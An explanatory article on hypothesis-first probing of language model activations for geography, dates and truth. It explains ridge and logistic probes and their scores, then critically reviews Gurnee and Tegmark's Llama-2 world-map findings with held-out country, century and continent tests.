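# Hypothesis-First Probing for Space, Time and Truth in Language Models

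## What does it mean to guess a variable and then probe for it?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal numbers. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as the latitude of a city named in the text. The researcher records the numbers that the network computes while processing the text, and fits a small statistical model, the probe, to predict the property from them. If the probe predicts well on inputs that were not used to fit it, the property is *decodable* from the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. For some years most probing research focused on properties of language itself, such as parts of speech, sentence structure and tense. From about 2022 researchers increasingly probed large language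 models for facts about the world, such as where a place lies, when something happened or whether a statement is true.

### From a place name to a list of numbers

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, a model might split "Caspian Sea" into "Casp", "ian" and "Sea", though the split varies between models. The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one long list of numbers per vocabulary entry. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) mainly studies Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, where each list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Right after this lookup, the list for "Sea" is the same whether the text names the Caspian Sea or the North Sea.

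The lists then go through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, but only forwards in the text, so "Sea" can receive something from "Casp" and "Casp" can receive nothing from "Sea". A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each adds its own output to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

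$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The running list $h$ is the *residual stream*. Its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and most probes for space, time and truth take activations as input. Because the blocks only add, the activation of "Sea" after layer 20 equals the list from the lookup table plus everything the twenty layers have added. Later layers work only from the tokens' residual streams, so anything the model has computed about the Caspian Sea by then and will need later must be somewhere in those streams.

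Researchers usually take the activation of the last token of a name, since it is the only token in the name that can draw on all the others. Gurnee and Tegmark also relied on earlier work on how models recall facts, which found that information about a subject typically appears on the subject's last token.

There is no particular reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to be the latitude. Nothing in the design of the residual stream singles out individual numbers, and as Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation. A property may instead lie along a *direction*, meaning a fixed set of weights over all the numbers, and a linear probe is a search for such a direction. The idea that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds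 in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

### Fitting the probe

Take the world map. Gurnee and Tegmark ran 39,585 place names through each model and stored the activation of the last token at every layer. For a single layer this gives a table $A$ with one row per place and one column per number in the activation. A second table $Y$ holds the labels, here the latitude and longitude of each place from a public database. The language model never receives these labels and its own weights stay fixed throughout. The researchers set some of the rows aside as a test set and fitted the probe on the rest, the training set, by ridge regression:

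$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the sum of squared errors. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe with 8,192 weights per coordinate can fit chance patterns in the training places that don't hold for other places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation inside the training set, checking which value best predicts training examples left out of the fit. To predict the location of a new place name, the probe multiplies each number in the name's activation by the matching weight and adds up the products, once for latitude and once for longitude.

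A true/false label needs a small change, because a weighted sum can take any value and a probability cannot. The usual choice is logistic regression, which squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise $-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right]$ over the training statements, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This loss grows steeply when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label, and researchers often add the same kind of penalty on large weights. The points where $w \cdot h + b = 0$ form a flat boundary through activation space. If true statements fall on one side of it and false ones on the other, $w$ is a candidate for a *truth direction*. Researchers can also find a direction without optimisation, by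 subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

A small neural network would sometimes score higher than a linear probe, but we could no longer tell how much of the work the language model had done and how much the probe had added. Belinkov reports that several groups prefer linear probes for this kind of reason. He also notes that Pimentel and colleagues disagreed in 2020, arguing that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of the information in an activation. They are right about that, but the total information is of limited interest here. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeats a point from the same group that an activation can never carry more information about a target than the input that produced it. The words "Caspian Sea" already determine a latitude for anyone with an atlas. A weak probe is better for testing whether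 the model has put that latitude into a form that later layers could easily use.

The test set guards against memorisation as long as it contains no near-copies of the training examples. To keep near-copies out, Gurnee and Tegmark put all songs, films and books by the same creator on the same side of the split, and did the same with New York buildings in the same complex. They also rearranged names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" into "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not be applied to the token of a state's name. A stricter *held-out test* removes a whole category from training, such as every place in one country. *Transfer* is how well a probe fitted on one dataset performs on another.

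### What the scores measure

For numerical targets the standard score is R-squared, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions give 1. A probe that finds nothing and always predicts the average gets 0, the chance value, and worse predictions on test data can give a negative score. Because of the denominator, R-squared depends on how spread out the places are. Suppose a latitude probe has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 5 degrees. If the places lie all over the world, with a standard deviation in latitude of 25 degrees, R-squared is 1 − 25/625, or 0.96. Within New York City, where latitudes differ by a fraction of a degree, the same error would give an R-squared in the negative thousands.

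For true/false targets, many studies report accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is 0.5 by chance when half the statements are true. Others report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

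AUROC can stay high while accuracy falls. Suppose a probe scores three true statements at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones at 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, accuracy is 0.83. If all six scores were halved, as could happen when the probe is applied to a new kind of sentence, AUROC would still be 0.89, but every score would fall below the cutoff and accuracy would drop to 0.5. A high AUROC therefore shows that the direction tends to rank true statements above false ones, but not that the probe labels them accurately at a given cutoff.

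### Starting from a guess, or from the network

In a *hypothesis-first study*, the researcher chooses a variable before looking inside the model. If the variable is the truth of simple statements, for example, the researcher builds a dataset of true and false sentences that are otherwise as alike as possible. The next step is to choose which token and layer to probe. Most studies use the last token, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that some average over all tokens, and that results are sensitive to such decisions. The researcher then fits the probe and scores it. Fitting one probe per layer takes little compute, so researchers often do that and plot the score against depth. Reporting only the layer with the best test score slightly inflates the result, which researchers can avoid by using a third split of the data only to pick the layer.

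*Bottom-up search* decomposes the network into parts and then tries to say what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this "reverse engineering" and contrasts it with "concept-based interpretability", which proposes a concept and looks for the parts of the network that correspond to it. A leading tool for reverse engineering is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The case for reverse engineering is that a probe can find only what somebody has already named and defined, while a network may solve a problem in a way nobody would have thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only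 in retrospect.

One reason to start from a guess is that labels for some variables are easy to get. Public databases list coordinates and dates for tens of thousands of names, and Gurnee and Tegmark needed little more than some queries and a filter that dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. Labelling is harder for some other concepts. Sharkey and colleagues warn that it may take "substantial human effort", and even for truth, where simple statements can be generated from tables of facts, somebody must decide which sorts of statement to include. Another reason is that the results are easy to interpret. A latitude probe outputs degrees, which anyone can plot on a map, whereas a feature from a bottom-up search has no name, and somebody has to work out what it represents.

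Perhaps the better reason to guess first is that a guess can turn out wrong. "Latitude is linearly decodable from the last token at layer 50" is a definite claim, and an R-squared near zero on the test set would be strong evidence against it. The same result would be only weak evidence that the model has no information about latitude. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

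A high score needs as much care as a low one. *Confirmation risk* is the chance that a probe finds the variable sought although the model does not represent or use it as supposed, and there are four ways for this to happen:

- The text may give the answer away, in which case, as Garg argues, a respectable R-squared may reflect only what the input already predicts without the model's help.
- The probe may assemble the variable itself, as when Gurnee and Tegmark consider a latitude probe that merely adds up signals for membership in each country, weighted by that country's latitude.
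- The probe may pick up a *confound*, a variable that goes along with the target in the data, in the way that word frequency goes along with part of speech in an example from Barez and colleagues.
- The model may make no use of the information, since, as Belinkov stresses, a probe fitted after the fact has no connection with the predictions that the model goes on to make.

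## What did probes for places and dates find?

Text contains geographical information even before a language model processes it. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, expected people to write about neighbouring cities in similar contexts, so that Memphis would share more contexts with Nashville than with Chicago in newspapers. They sampled three American newspapers from the mid-1990s and counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph. Latent semantic analysis, a matrix technique, then compressed the counts into 300 numbers per word, with similar numbers for words that occur in similar contexts. They used these numbers to compute a similarity score for every pair among 50 large US cities, and an algorithm placed similar cities close together on a flat map.

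The algorithm received no coordinates, so its map had no fixed north or south, and the researchers had to align it with the real map before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a sheet that showed no borders, the correlation for their averaged marks was 0.56. News stories often open with a city and its state, so two cities in Tennessee could look alike just because the state's name follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore also counted how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a mixed collection of a trillion words. The correlation was still 0.32, so the newspaper format can't fully explain the result.

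In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants into short sentences such as "He lives in X". They then fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude to the averaged activations of the last four layers. They compared three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is often close enough to identify the continent but little more.

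As a control, Liétard and colleagues also trained the probe on coordinates shuffled among the cities. The error on the real data was lower than in the control by 56% for the larger BERT, 50% for Word2Vec and 36% for GPT-2. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, Word2Vec did better than every language model on the cities. They called the geographic knowledge in these models "limited", though the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones.

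### Six datasets, from the world to one city

Gurnee and Tegmark thought model size explained the weak result. The largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters, and Llama-2 70B, the largest in their own study, has about 200 times as many. They also used far more data, 186,669 entries in all, and probed for dates as well as places.

Three of their datasets cover space at different scales. The world dataset mixes towns, natural features and structures. The US dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and excludes places outside the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. Many American place names are ambiguous (there are 31 Washington Counties), so the researchers kept a duplicate name only if the most populous place with that name had at least twice the population of the next. The New York dataset comes from the city's list of points of interest, including schools, places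 of worship, bridges and public housing.

The other three datasets cover time. One contains people who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, up to 350 per decade, and the probe predicts the year of death. Another contains songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the probe predicts the release date. The last contains New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. A probe can date a headline only if the headline describes an event, so Gurnee and Tegmark kept headlines from the first ten pages and from desks that cover current events and obituaries, and dropped those with a question mark.

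Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the entries include the creator, as in "Stephen King's It". The data is split by creator, so all of a creator's works are in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe could learn roughly when King was writing from one of his novels and use that to date another. Garg checked every row of the released data and confirmed that it follows this split and the matching one for New York building complexes.

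The world data come from English Wikipedia, which favours English-speaking countries. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the data include far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country, so a probe could learn to associate the word "station" with Britain.

### Scores, layers and model size

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each entry through base versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through six models from the Pythia family with 160 million to 6.9 billion. They fitted one probe per layer, on the last token. The scores they report in most detail come from a layer 60% of the way through the model. All the figures below are R-squared on test data.

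| Dataset | Entries | Example | Llama-2 7B, linear | Llama-2 70B, linear | Llama-2 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | "St. Peter's Basilica" | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | "Fenway Park" | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | "Borden Avenue Bridge" | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | "Cleopatra" | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
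| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | "Stephen King's It" | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R-squared of 0.911 means the typical error is about 30% of the standard deviation, since the square root of 1 − 0.911 is 0.30. That is accurate enough to draw a recognisable world map. For New York the same calculation gives 80%, so the typical error is only a fifth smaller than it would be if the probe always guessed the average position. For headlines it gives 50%. If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, the standard deviation would be a little over three years and the typical error about a year and a half.

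Every model did worst on the New York dataset, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because few people write about a particular public school or bridge. But the largest model also had its biggest relative lead over the smaller ones on this dataset, and they suggest that large enough models could eventually have detailed maps of single cities. A rise from 0.22 to 0.36 is weak evidence for that, particularly as a building's location may be predictable from street and neighbourhood names alone. Garg tests this possibility with a text floor, the score a predictor reaches using only the wording.

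Larger models scored higher on all six datasets, but how much size helps depends on the measure. A 500-kilometre error matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark also computed a *proximity error*. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over countries, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 70B both had a proximity error of 0.071 on the world dataset, despite the tenfold difference in size. In New York, the error fell from 0.331 for the 7B model to 0.262 for the 70B model. The 7B model may already have had most of the information about well-known places, leaving the larger model more to add about obscure ones.

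The amount of training text also seems to matter. Llama-2 scored much higher than Pythia throughout, even though the largest Pythia model is almost the same size as the smallest Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on only 300 billion. They did not test this separately, and the two model families also differ in other ways.

Within each model, scores rose smoothly over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Part of this rise must come from combining the tokens in each name. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that Pythia splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three. Attention has to gather information from these tokens at the last one before the model can retrieve facts about what the name refers to. Retrieval also takes several layers. The research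 on factual recall that Gurnee and Tegmark relied on places it in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, roughly where the probe's score rises. The plateau suggests that later layers add little more information about place or date.

### Why the nonlinear probe matters

Most earlier evidence for linear directions concerned properties with a few possible values, such as whether a word is in French. Latitude and time are continuous, and it wasn't obvious that a model would represent them along straight lines. If a model stored latitude along a curve that brought the poles close together in activation space, a linear probe would miss much of the information, and a nonlinear probe would score clearly higher.

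Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the models represent space and time linearly by comparing the linear probe with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units. Across the three Llama-2 models and six datasets, the network scored higher in nine of eighteen comparisons, never by more than 0.02. It scored lower in the other nine, by almost 0.10 for headlines in the 7B model. They took this as "strong evidence" that the representations are linear, and added in the same sentence that space and time are "at the very least" linearly decodable.

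The second wording is safer. A network of this kind can imitate a weighted sum almost exactly, so if it scores lower on test data, it has either trained less well or memorised quirks of the training set. The network for Llama-2 70B had about two million weights and fewer than 40,000 training examples. A better nonlinear probe might have found more, but on the world map the linear probe already scored 0.911 out of a possible 1, so no probe could improve on it by more than 0.089.

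*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), however, found that a small neural network was a more accurate probe for position than ordinary linear regression, in experiments that included a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model. The paper concludes that nonlinear probes are better suited to capturing position in more complex tasks. A model's representation of position may therefore be linear for places that appear often in its training text, and less so for positions it has to infer.

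### What the prompt changes

A model that only predicts the next token processes a place name without access to the text that follows. After "Caspian Sea", that text might be about the sea's location, depth or fish. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore reasoned that the name's activation should be useful for many possible continuations, and that a probe should find the location there even if the prompt contains no request for it. To check, they put different text before the names in each dataset and refitted the probes.

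Adding a prompt that asked for the fact, such as "What is the latitude and longitude of", made little or no difference to the scores. A hint that the place was in the United States or in New York had similarly little effect, even though it could in principle distinguish one City Hall from another. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores by more than the researchers had expected. Writing names entirely in capitals lowered them less. Capitals split a name into unfamiliar tokens, which probably makes it harder for the early layers to recognise it.

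When ten random tokens came before a place name, the probe recovered the location less accurately, even though the name and the location were unchanged. This is a problem for the simple view that each name always activates the same stored location. A direction that weakens in irrelevant context would be a poor guide to what information a model has available when it processes ordinary, messy text. The experiment doesn't settle how serious this is, since people rarely write random tokens before place names.

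The score rose noticeably when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop to each headline and probed the full stop instead of the last word. The last word of a headline may reveal little about its date, as with "Hajj", which happens every year. The model seems to collect some summary of a sentence at its closing punctuation. With headlines, the usual last-word probe underestimated the information that was linearly available one token later.

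Abdi, Hermosillo Valadez and Yerebakan (2024), in *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with Llama-2, probing the names of 117 body parts for their positions in a human atlas. Again, prompts and nonlinear probes made little difference, and larger models did better. The average error was 8.3 units for the 7B model, against 20.7 for a baseline that used the position of the most similar name. However, with a random split and so few landmarks, the training set may have contained close neighbours of the test items. A probe trained on the position of one vertebra could place the next with little other anatomical information.

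### A world model, or its ingredients?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their study as a test of whether language models learn a huge collection of superficial statistics or a *world model*, a more compact and coherent representation of whatever produced the text. They concluded that their evidence favours the second view, and that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model".

"Ingredients" is an important qualification, because a map with dates does not by itself let a model work out what would happen if something in the world changed. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that a fuller causal model builds on these coordinates. They also concede that the probe might assemble the coordinate itself and that the model might not use it. To address these doubts, they held out whole regions and periods, fitted probes to a few principal components, and looked for single neurons that respond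 to place or date. They guess that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place stored as a mixture of the nearest points. Larger models would then have finer meshes, perhaps down to neighbourhoods.

Showing that a language model learns more than superficial statistics requires measuring what such statistics can do, and the 2021 comparison with Word2Vec suggested that they can do quite a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test fixed word vectors on their own data, but Barenholtz did, representing each name by the average of the vectors of its words. On the original split, these averages reached an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. Barenholtz also reproduced the Llama-2 results, confirming that the language model has a large advantage. Most of that advantage, though, came from assigning places to the right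 country and people to the right century, and neither method was good at ordering items within those groups. As the New York scores also seemed to show, there is strong evidence for a coarse map but little for a fine one.

### Newer models and different questions

Llama-2 dates from 2023. Most of the 2025 and 2026 studies changed both the model and the question, so comparing their scores directly with 0.911 doesn't show whether the maps have improved.

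Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and others. These return a single vector for a text and keep their inner layers hidden, so there are no activations to probe. The researchers picked $K$ pairs of texts from opposite ends of a period, with vectors $p_i$ and $q_i$, and added up the differences to get a direction for time. They then scored every text $c$ by its cosine with that direction:

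$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - q_i), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

This method needs labels only for the seed texts. Feuerstein and colleagues sorted all the texts by score and compared the resulting ranking with the true order. They used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and news from May 2020 to October 2025, and report that the rankings recover meaningful chronological structure, as similar rankings do for geography. The result extends the idea to systems whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the task is easier in one respect, because a presidential address refers to many of the wars, bills and crises of its year, while the original probes dated people such as Cleopatra from their names alone.

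Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested the opposite direction, from coordinates to words. They gave GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B a location in Los Angeles or London and compared the model's description with an Airbnb host's description of the same spot. Without extra training, the first two models scored below a baseline that returned a random host's description, and Gemma-4 scored only slightly above it. Chu and colleagues infer that the models have limited knowledge of the two cities, which would fit the poor New York results from 2023. But the scores measure similarity of wording as well as meaning, so a model without extra training could know the area and still lose points to a random host's description, which is already written in the style of an Airbnb listing.

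After fine-tuning on pairs of locations and descriptions, the models did much better at the training locations. For areas left out of the training data, they did better when they received the location as a continuous vector than as written digits. Layer-by-layer probes of the tuned models gave results consistent with an internal spatial arrangement. Finding the location in these models' activations is less surprising than finding it in a model given only a place name, because these models received the location as input.

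Relations between places are a further test, because a model might have rough coordinates for two towns and still be unable to say which is further west. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked Llama, Mistral and small Qwen models about direction, distance and shared borders between local wards in English cities and towns. Linear probes on the activations generalised well to new wording and to a region left out of training, except in the Mistral models. The models' own answers were less reliable. They did moderately well on multiple-choice questions, but their answers about a relation and its opposite were often inconsistent. Adding the measured distances to the question did not help.

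Models fail most clearly when a task needs both place and time. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, tested eight open chat models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 families with more than 320,000 questions about 289 cities in 37 time zones. They examined the models' answers and did not train probes on activations for this test. Each question gave the date and time in one city, and the model had to work out the time there some hours later, the time in a second city at that moment, or the time in the second city some hours later.

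Llama-3 70B got almost everything right when a question involved only one city. It answered 56.1% correctly when it had to convert the time to another city, and 33.4% when it also had to add hours. The largest Qwen2 model scored 18.0% and 9.4% on those two tasks. The paper's introduction gives a lower best figure, 25.4%, for questions that combine time and place. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as a measure of current systems. But they are from the same generation as the models with the impressive maps, and one of those, Llama-2, is in the same family as Llama-3.

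Even if the model used a good map, the map would not be enough for this task. If longitudes in the world dataset had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R-squared of 0.911 would leave a typical error of 21 degrees, or 1.4 hours at the Earth's rotation of 15 degrees an hour. Time zones also follow political borders. The model has to recall the zone as a fact about the city and then do the subtraction. Holtermann and colleagues found that models could often name a city's time zone when asked directly but still failed to apply it. Including the zones in the question improved the answers, mostly for cities whose zone the model could already name.

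## Does the map come from the model or from the probe?

A probe needs the true coordinates of thousands of places before it can draw a map from activations, so some of the map's geometry may come from those labels and not from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection against their own results. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, active only when a place is in that country, and these directions are almost at right angles to one another. The model could then sort places by country, but nothing in it would put Norway nearer to Sweden than to Kenya. A linear probe could still predict latitude by giving each country's direction a weight equal to the country's average latitude.

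### A latitude probe for a model without latitude

Take six cities, with rounded latitudes: Oslo (60), Trondheim (63), Paris (49), Marseille (43), Nairobi (−1) and Mombasa (−4). If the activations reveal only the country, the best a probe can do is predict 61.5 for both Norwegian cities, 46 for both French ones and −2.5 for both Kenyan ones. The squared errors add up to 27. The average of the six latitudes is 35, and the squared distances from that average add up to 4,486, so

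$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{27}{4486} \approx 0.994$$

Real places behave similarly, because most countries are small compared with the world. When Barenholtz predicted that every place in the world dataset was at the average position of its country, R-squared was 0.96. That is higher than the 0.911 of the probe on Llama-2 70B, so the probe's high score is no evidence against the objection. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction of the probe on the 7B model with the average prediction for that country, R-squared rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the probe predicted within countries lowered its score overall.

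Chat models' answers show a similar gap between countries and cities. *GPSBench* (2026) gave models coordinates and asked for the place. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.8% of the time and the right city 23.0% of the time, while Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% and 1.0%. But a model with a real but imprecise map would make the same mistakes, since an error of 100 kilometres often changes the city and rarely the country.

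We can separate the two possibilities by leaving a whole country out of training. If the training data contain no Norwegian places, the Norway direction is never active, so the penalty on large weights keeps its weight at zero. For Oslo and Trondheim, the probe then predicts only its constant term, 21.75, which is halfway between the averages for France and Kenya and roughly the latitude of the Sahara. If we leave out each country in turn and pool the errors, R-squared falls from 0.994 to −1.24. If the model had a latitude direction instead, weights fitted on France and Kenya would also work for Norway.

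### Leaving out countries, boroughs and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on all six datasets and scored it by proximity error, for which random guessing gives 0.5. For example, if the probe puts Oslo in Denmark, and puts 50 of 1,000 places closer to Oslo's true location than it puts Oslo, then Oslo's proximity error is 0.05.

The table gives the results for Llama-2 70B. One pair of columns covers blocks, such as countries or centuries, and the other covers entity types, such as natural landmarks or books.

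| Dataset | Block | Error, block included | Error, block left out | Error, type included | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
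| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error more than doubled for held-out countries and rose by over half for held-out states and boroughs. Using a larger model hardly reduced the error for countries, which was 0.170 for the 7B model. Gurnee and Tegmark still describe generalisation as "clearly better than random" because every error is below 0.5. The error for New York's held-out boroughs is close to 0.5, and Garg calls that result only slightly better than chance.

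Random guessing is too easy a standard, though. A probe that reads only country membership would put an unfamiliar country in the middle of the map, which is a fairly safe guess. In the six-city example, the prediction for Oslo is 38 degrees off, but only two of the other five predictions, those for Paris and Marseille, are closer to Oslo's true position. The proximity error is therefore 0.4, even though the probe has no information about Norway. If places formed a two-dimensional bell curve around a centre, and the probe put all the others in their correct positions, guessing the centre would give an average error of about 0.28. The errors for held-out countries and states are still lower than this rough benchmark. The probes therefore probably find some information about regions missing from their training data, but less than a comparison with the random-guessing error of 0.5 suggests.

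### The right direction but the wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed each held-out country. It tended to place them in the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as "weak evidence" that the probe reads spatial information the model has learned, but memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

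The evidence is weak because membership features can produce the same pattern if some of them cover larger regions. Suppose the six-city model also has directions for "in Europe" and "in Africa", as strong as those for the countries. A probe fitted on France and Kenya divides the weight for French cities equally between "in France" and "in Europe". Norwegian cities also activate the European direction, so the probe now predicts about 34 degrees for Oslo. That is 26 degrees too far south, but it is correctly north of the training average of 21.75, even though the model still has no latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't rule out a hierarchy of this kind, which need not follow national borders.

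Barenholtz removed whole continents from the probe's training data, which also removes most of those larger regions. For Llama-2 7B, R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on a random split. In the Americas the median error in longitude was 152.5 degrees, about the difference between New York and Delhi. The test is severe because the Americas and Oceania lie at opposite ends of the longitude scale, so the probe has to extrapolate. As the six cities showed, a probe that just predicts the training average also gets a negative score. An axis fitted on four continents clearly did not extend to the fifth, though the activations may well contain more information about the missing continent than this probe could use. Larger models might do better, but Barenholtz tested none bigger than 7B.

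### Why dates hold up better

Leaving out a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, probably partly because most centuries have training data from before and after them, so the probe only has to interpolate. Changes between periods are also more gradual than changes between countries. People who died in 1390 and 1410 had similar names, titles and enemies, whereas the language of personal and place names can change abruptly at a border.

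Wider gaps support this explanation. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people and left out each in turn. For Llama-2 7B, the median error was between 97 and 133 years in the three middle periods, but 509 years in the earliest and 337 in the latest. The earliest period covers two thousand years, so large errors there are unsurprising. The latest runs only from 1815 to 2021, so a median error of 337 years means that more than half of the people who died in that period got a date outside it.

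R-squared pooled over the five periods was 0.19, down from 0.78 on a random split but better than for continents, where it was negative. The probe can place people in a missing century by interpolation, but there is little sign of a timeline that continues past the dates used to fit the probe.

### One map or several?

A probe might also assemble its map from separate pieces for different types of entity. If the model had one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, the probe could add them together, and the result would look like a single map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one type at a time when training the probe, except for types that make up most of a dataset, such as populated places or songs.

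The error rose only moderately for places and not at all for historical figures, which is good evidence against separate maps. It rose most for songs, films and books, from 0.159 to 0.271. The predictions for these works stayed largely in the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the higher error to differences in when each type was common. For example, if the films in the data are on average older than the songs, a probe fitted mostly on songs could date every film several years too late and still get their order right. These results don't answer the objection about countries, because a Norwegian lake and a Norwegian city would both activate the Norway direction.

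A probe with thousands of weights per coordinate can also memorise a good deal about its training data. To limit this, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their largest principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted probes with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the rank correlation between predictions and true values rose much faster than R-squared. Rank correlation depends only on order, so predicted latitudes of 10, 20 and 30 degrees for Marseille, Paris and Oslo would have a perfect rank correlation but a very low R-squared.

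Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that space and time account for enough of the variation to appear among the top dozen components, and that the extra weights mainly convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years. The test makes it unlikely that the maps depend on thousands of weights fitting chance patterns in the data. Feuerstein and colleagues support this with axes built from a few seed texts, whose few labels leave little room to memorise a table of countries or years.

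But country membership could pass the component test too. In the six-city example, two components capture every difference between the three countries, and a probe on those two still scores 0.994. In the real activations, Barenholtz found that country membership accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the variance, which is enough for it to appear among the largest components.

### Removing the country from the activations

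The best evidence against the simple form of the objection comes from removing country membership from the activations. Barenholtz subtracted everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then fitted new probes to what was left. For Llama-2 7B, R-squared fell from 0.88 to 0.01, but the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude.

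These results are compatible because differences within countries make up about 4% of total variation in latitude. A correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that 4%, which adds roughly 0.01 to R-squared. The original probe minimised total error, so these small differences had little influence on its weights.

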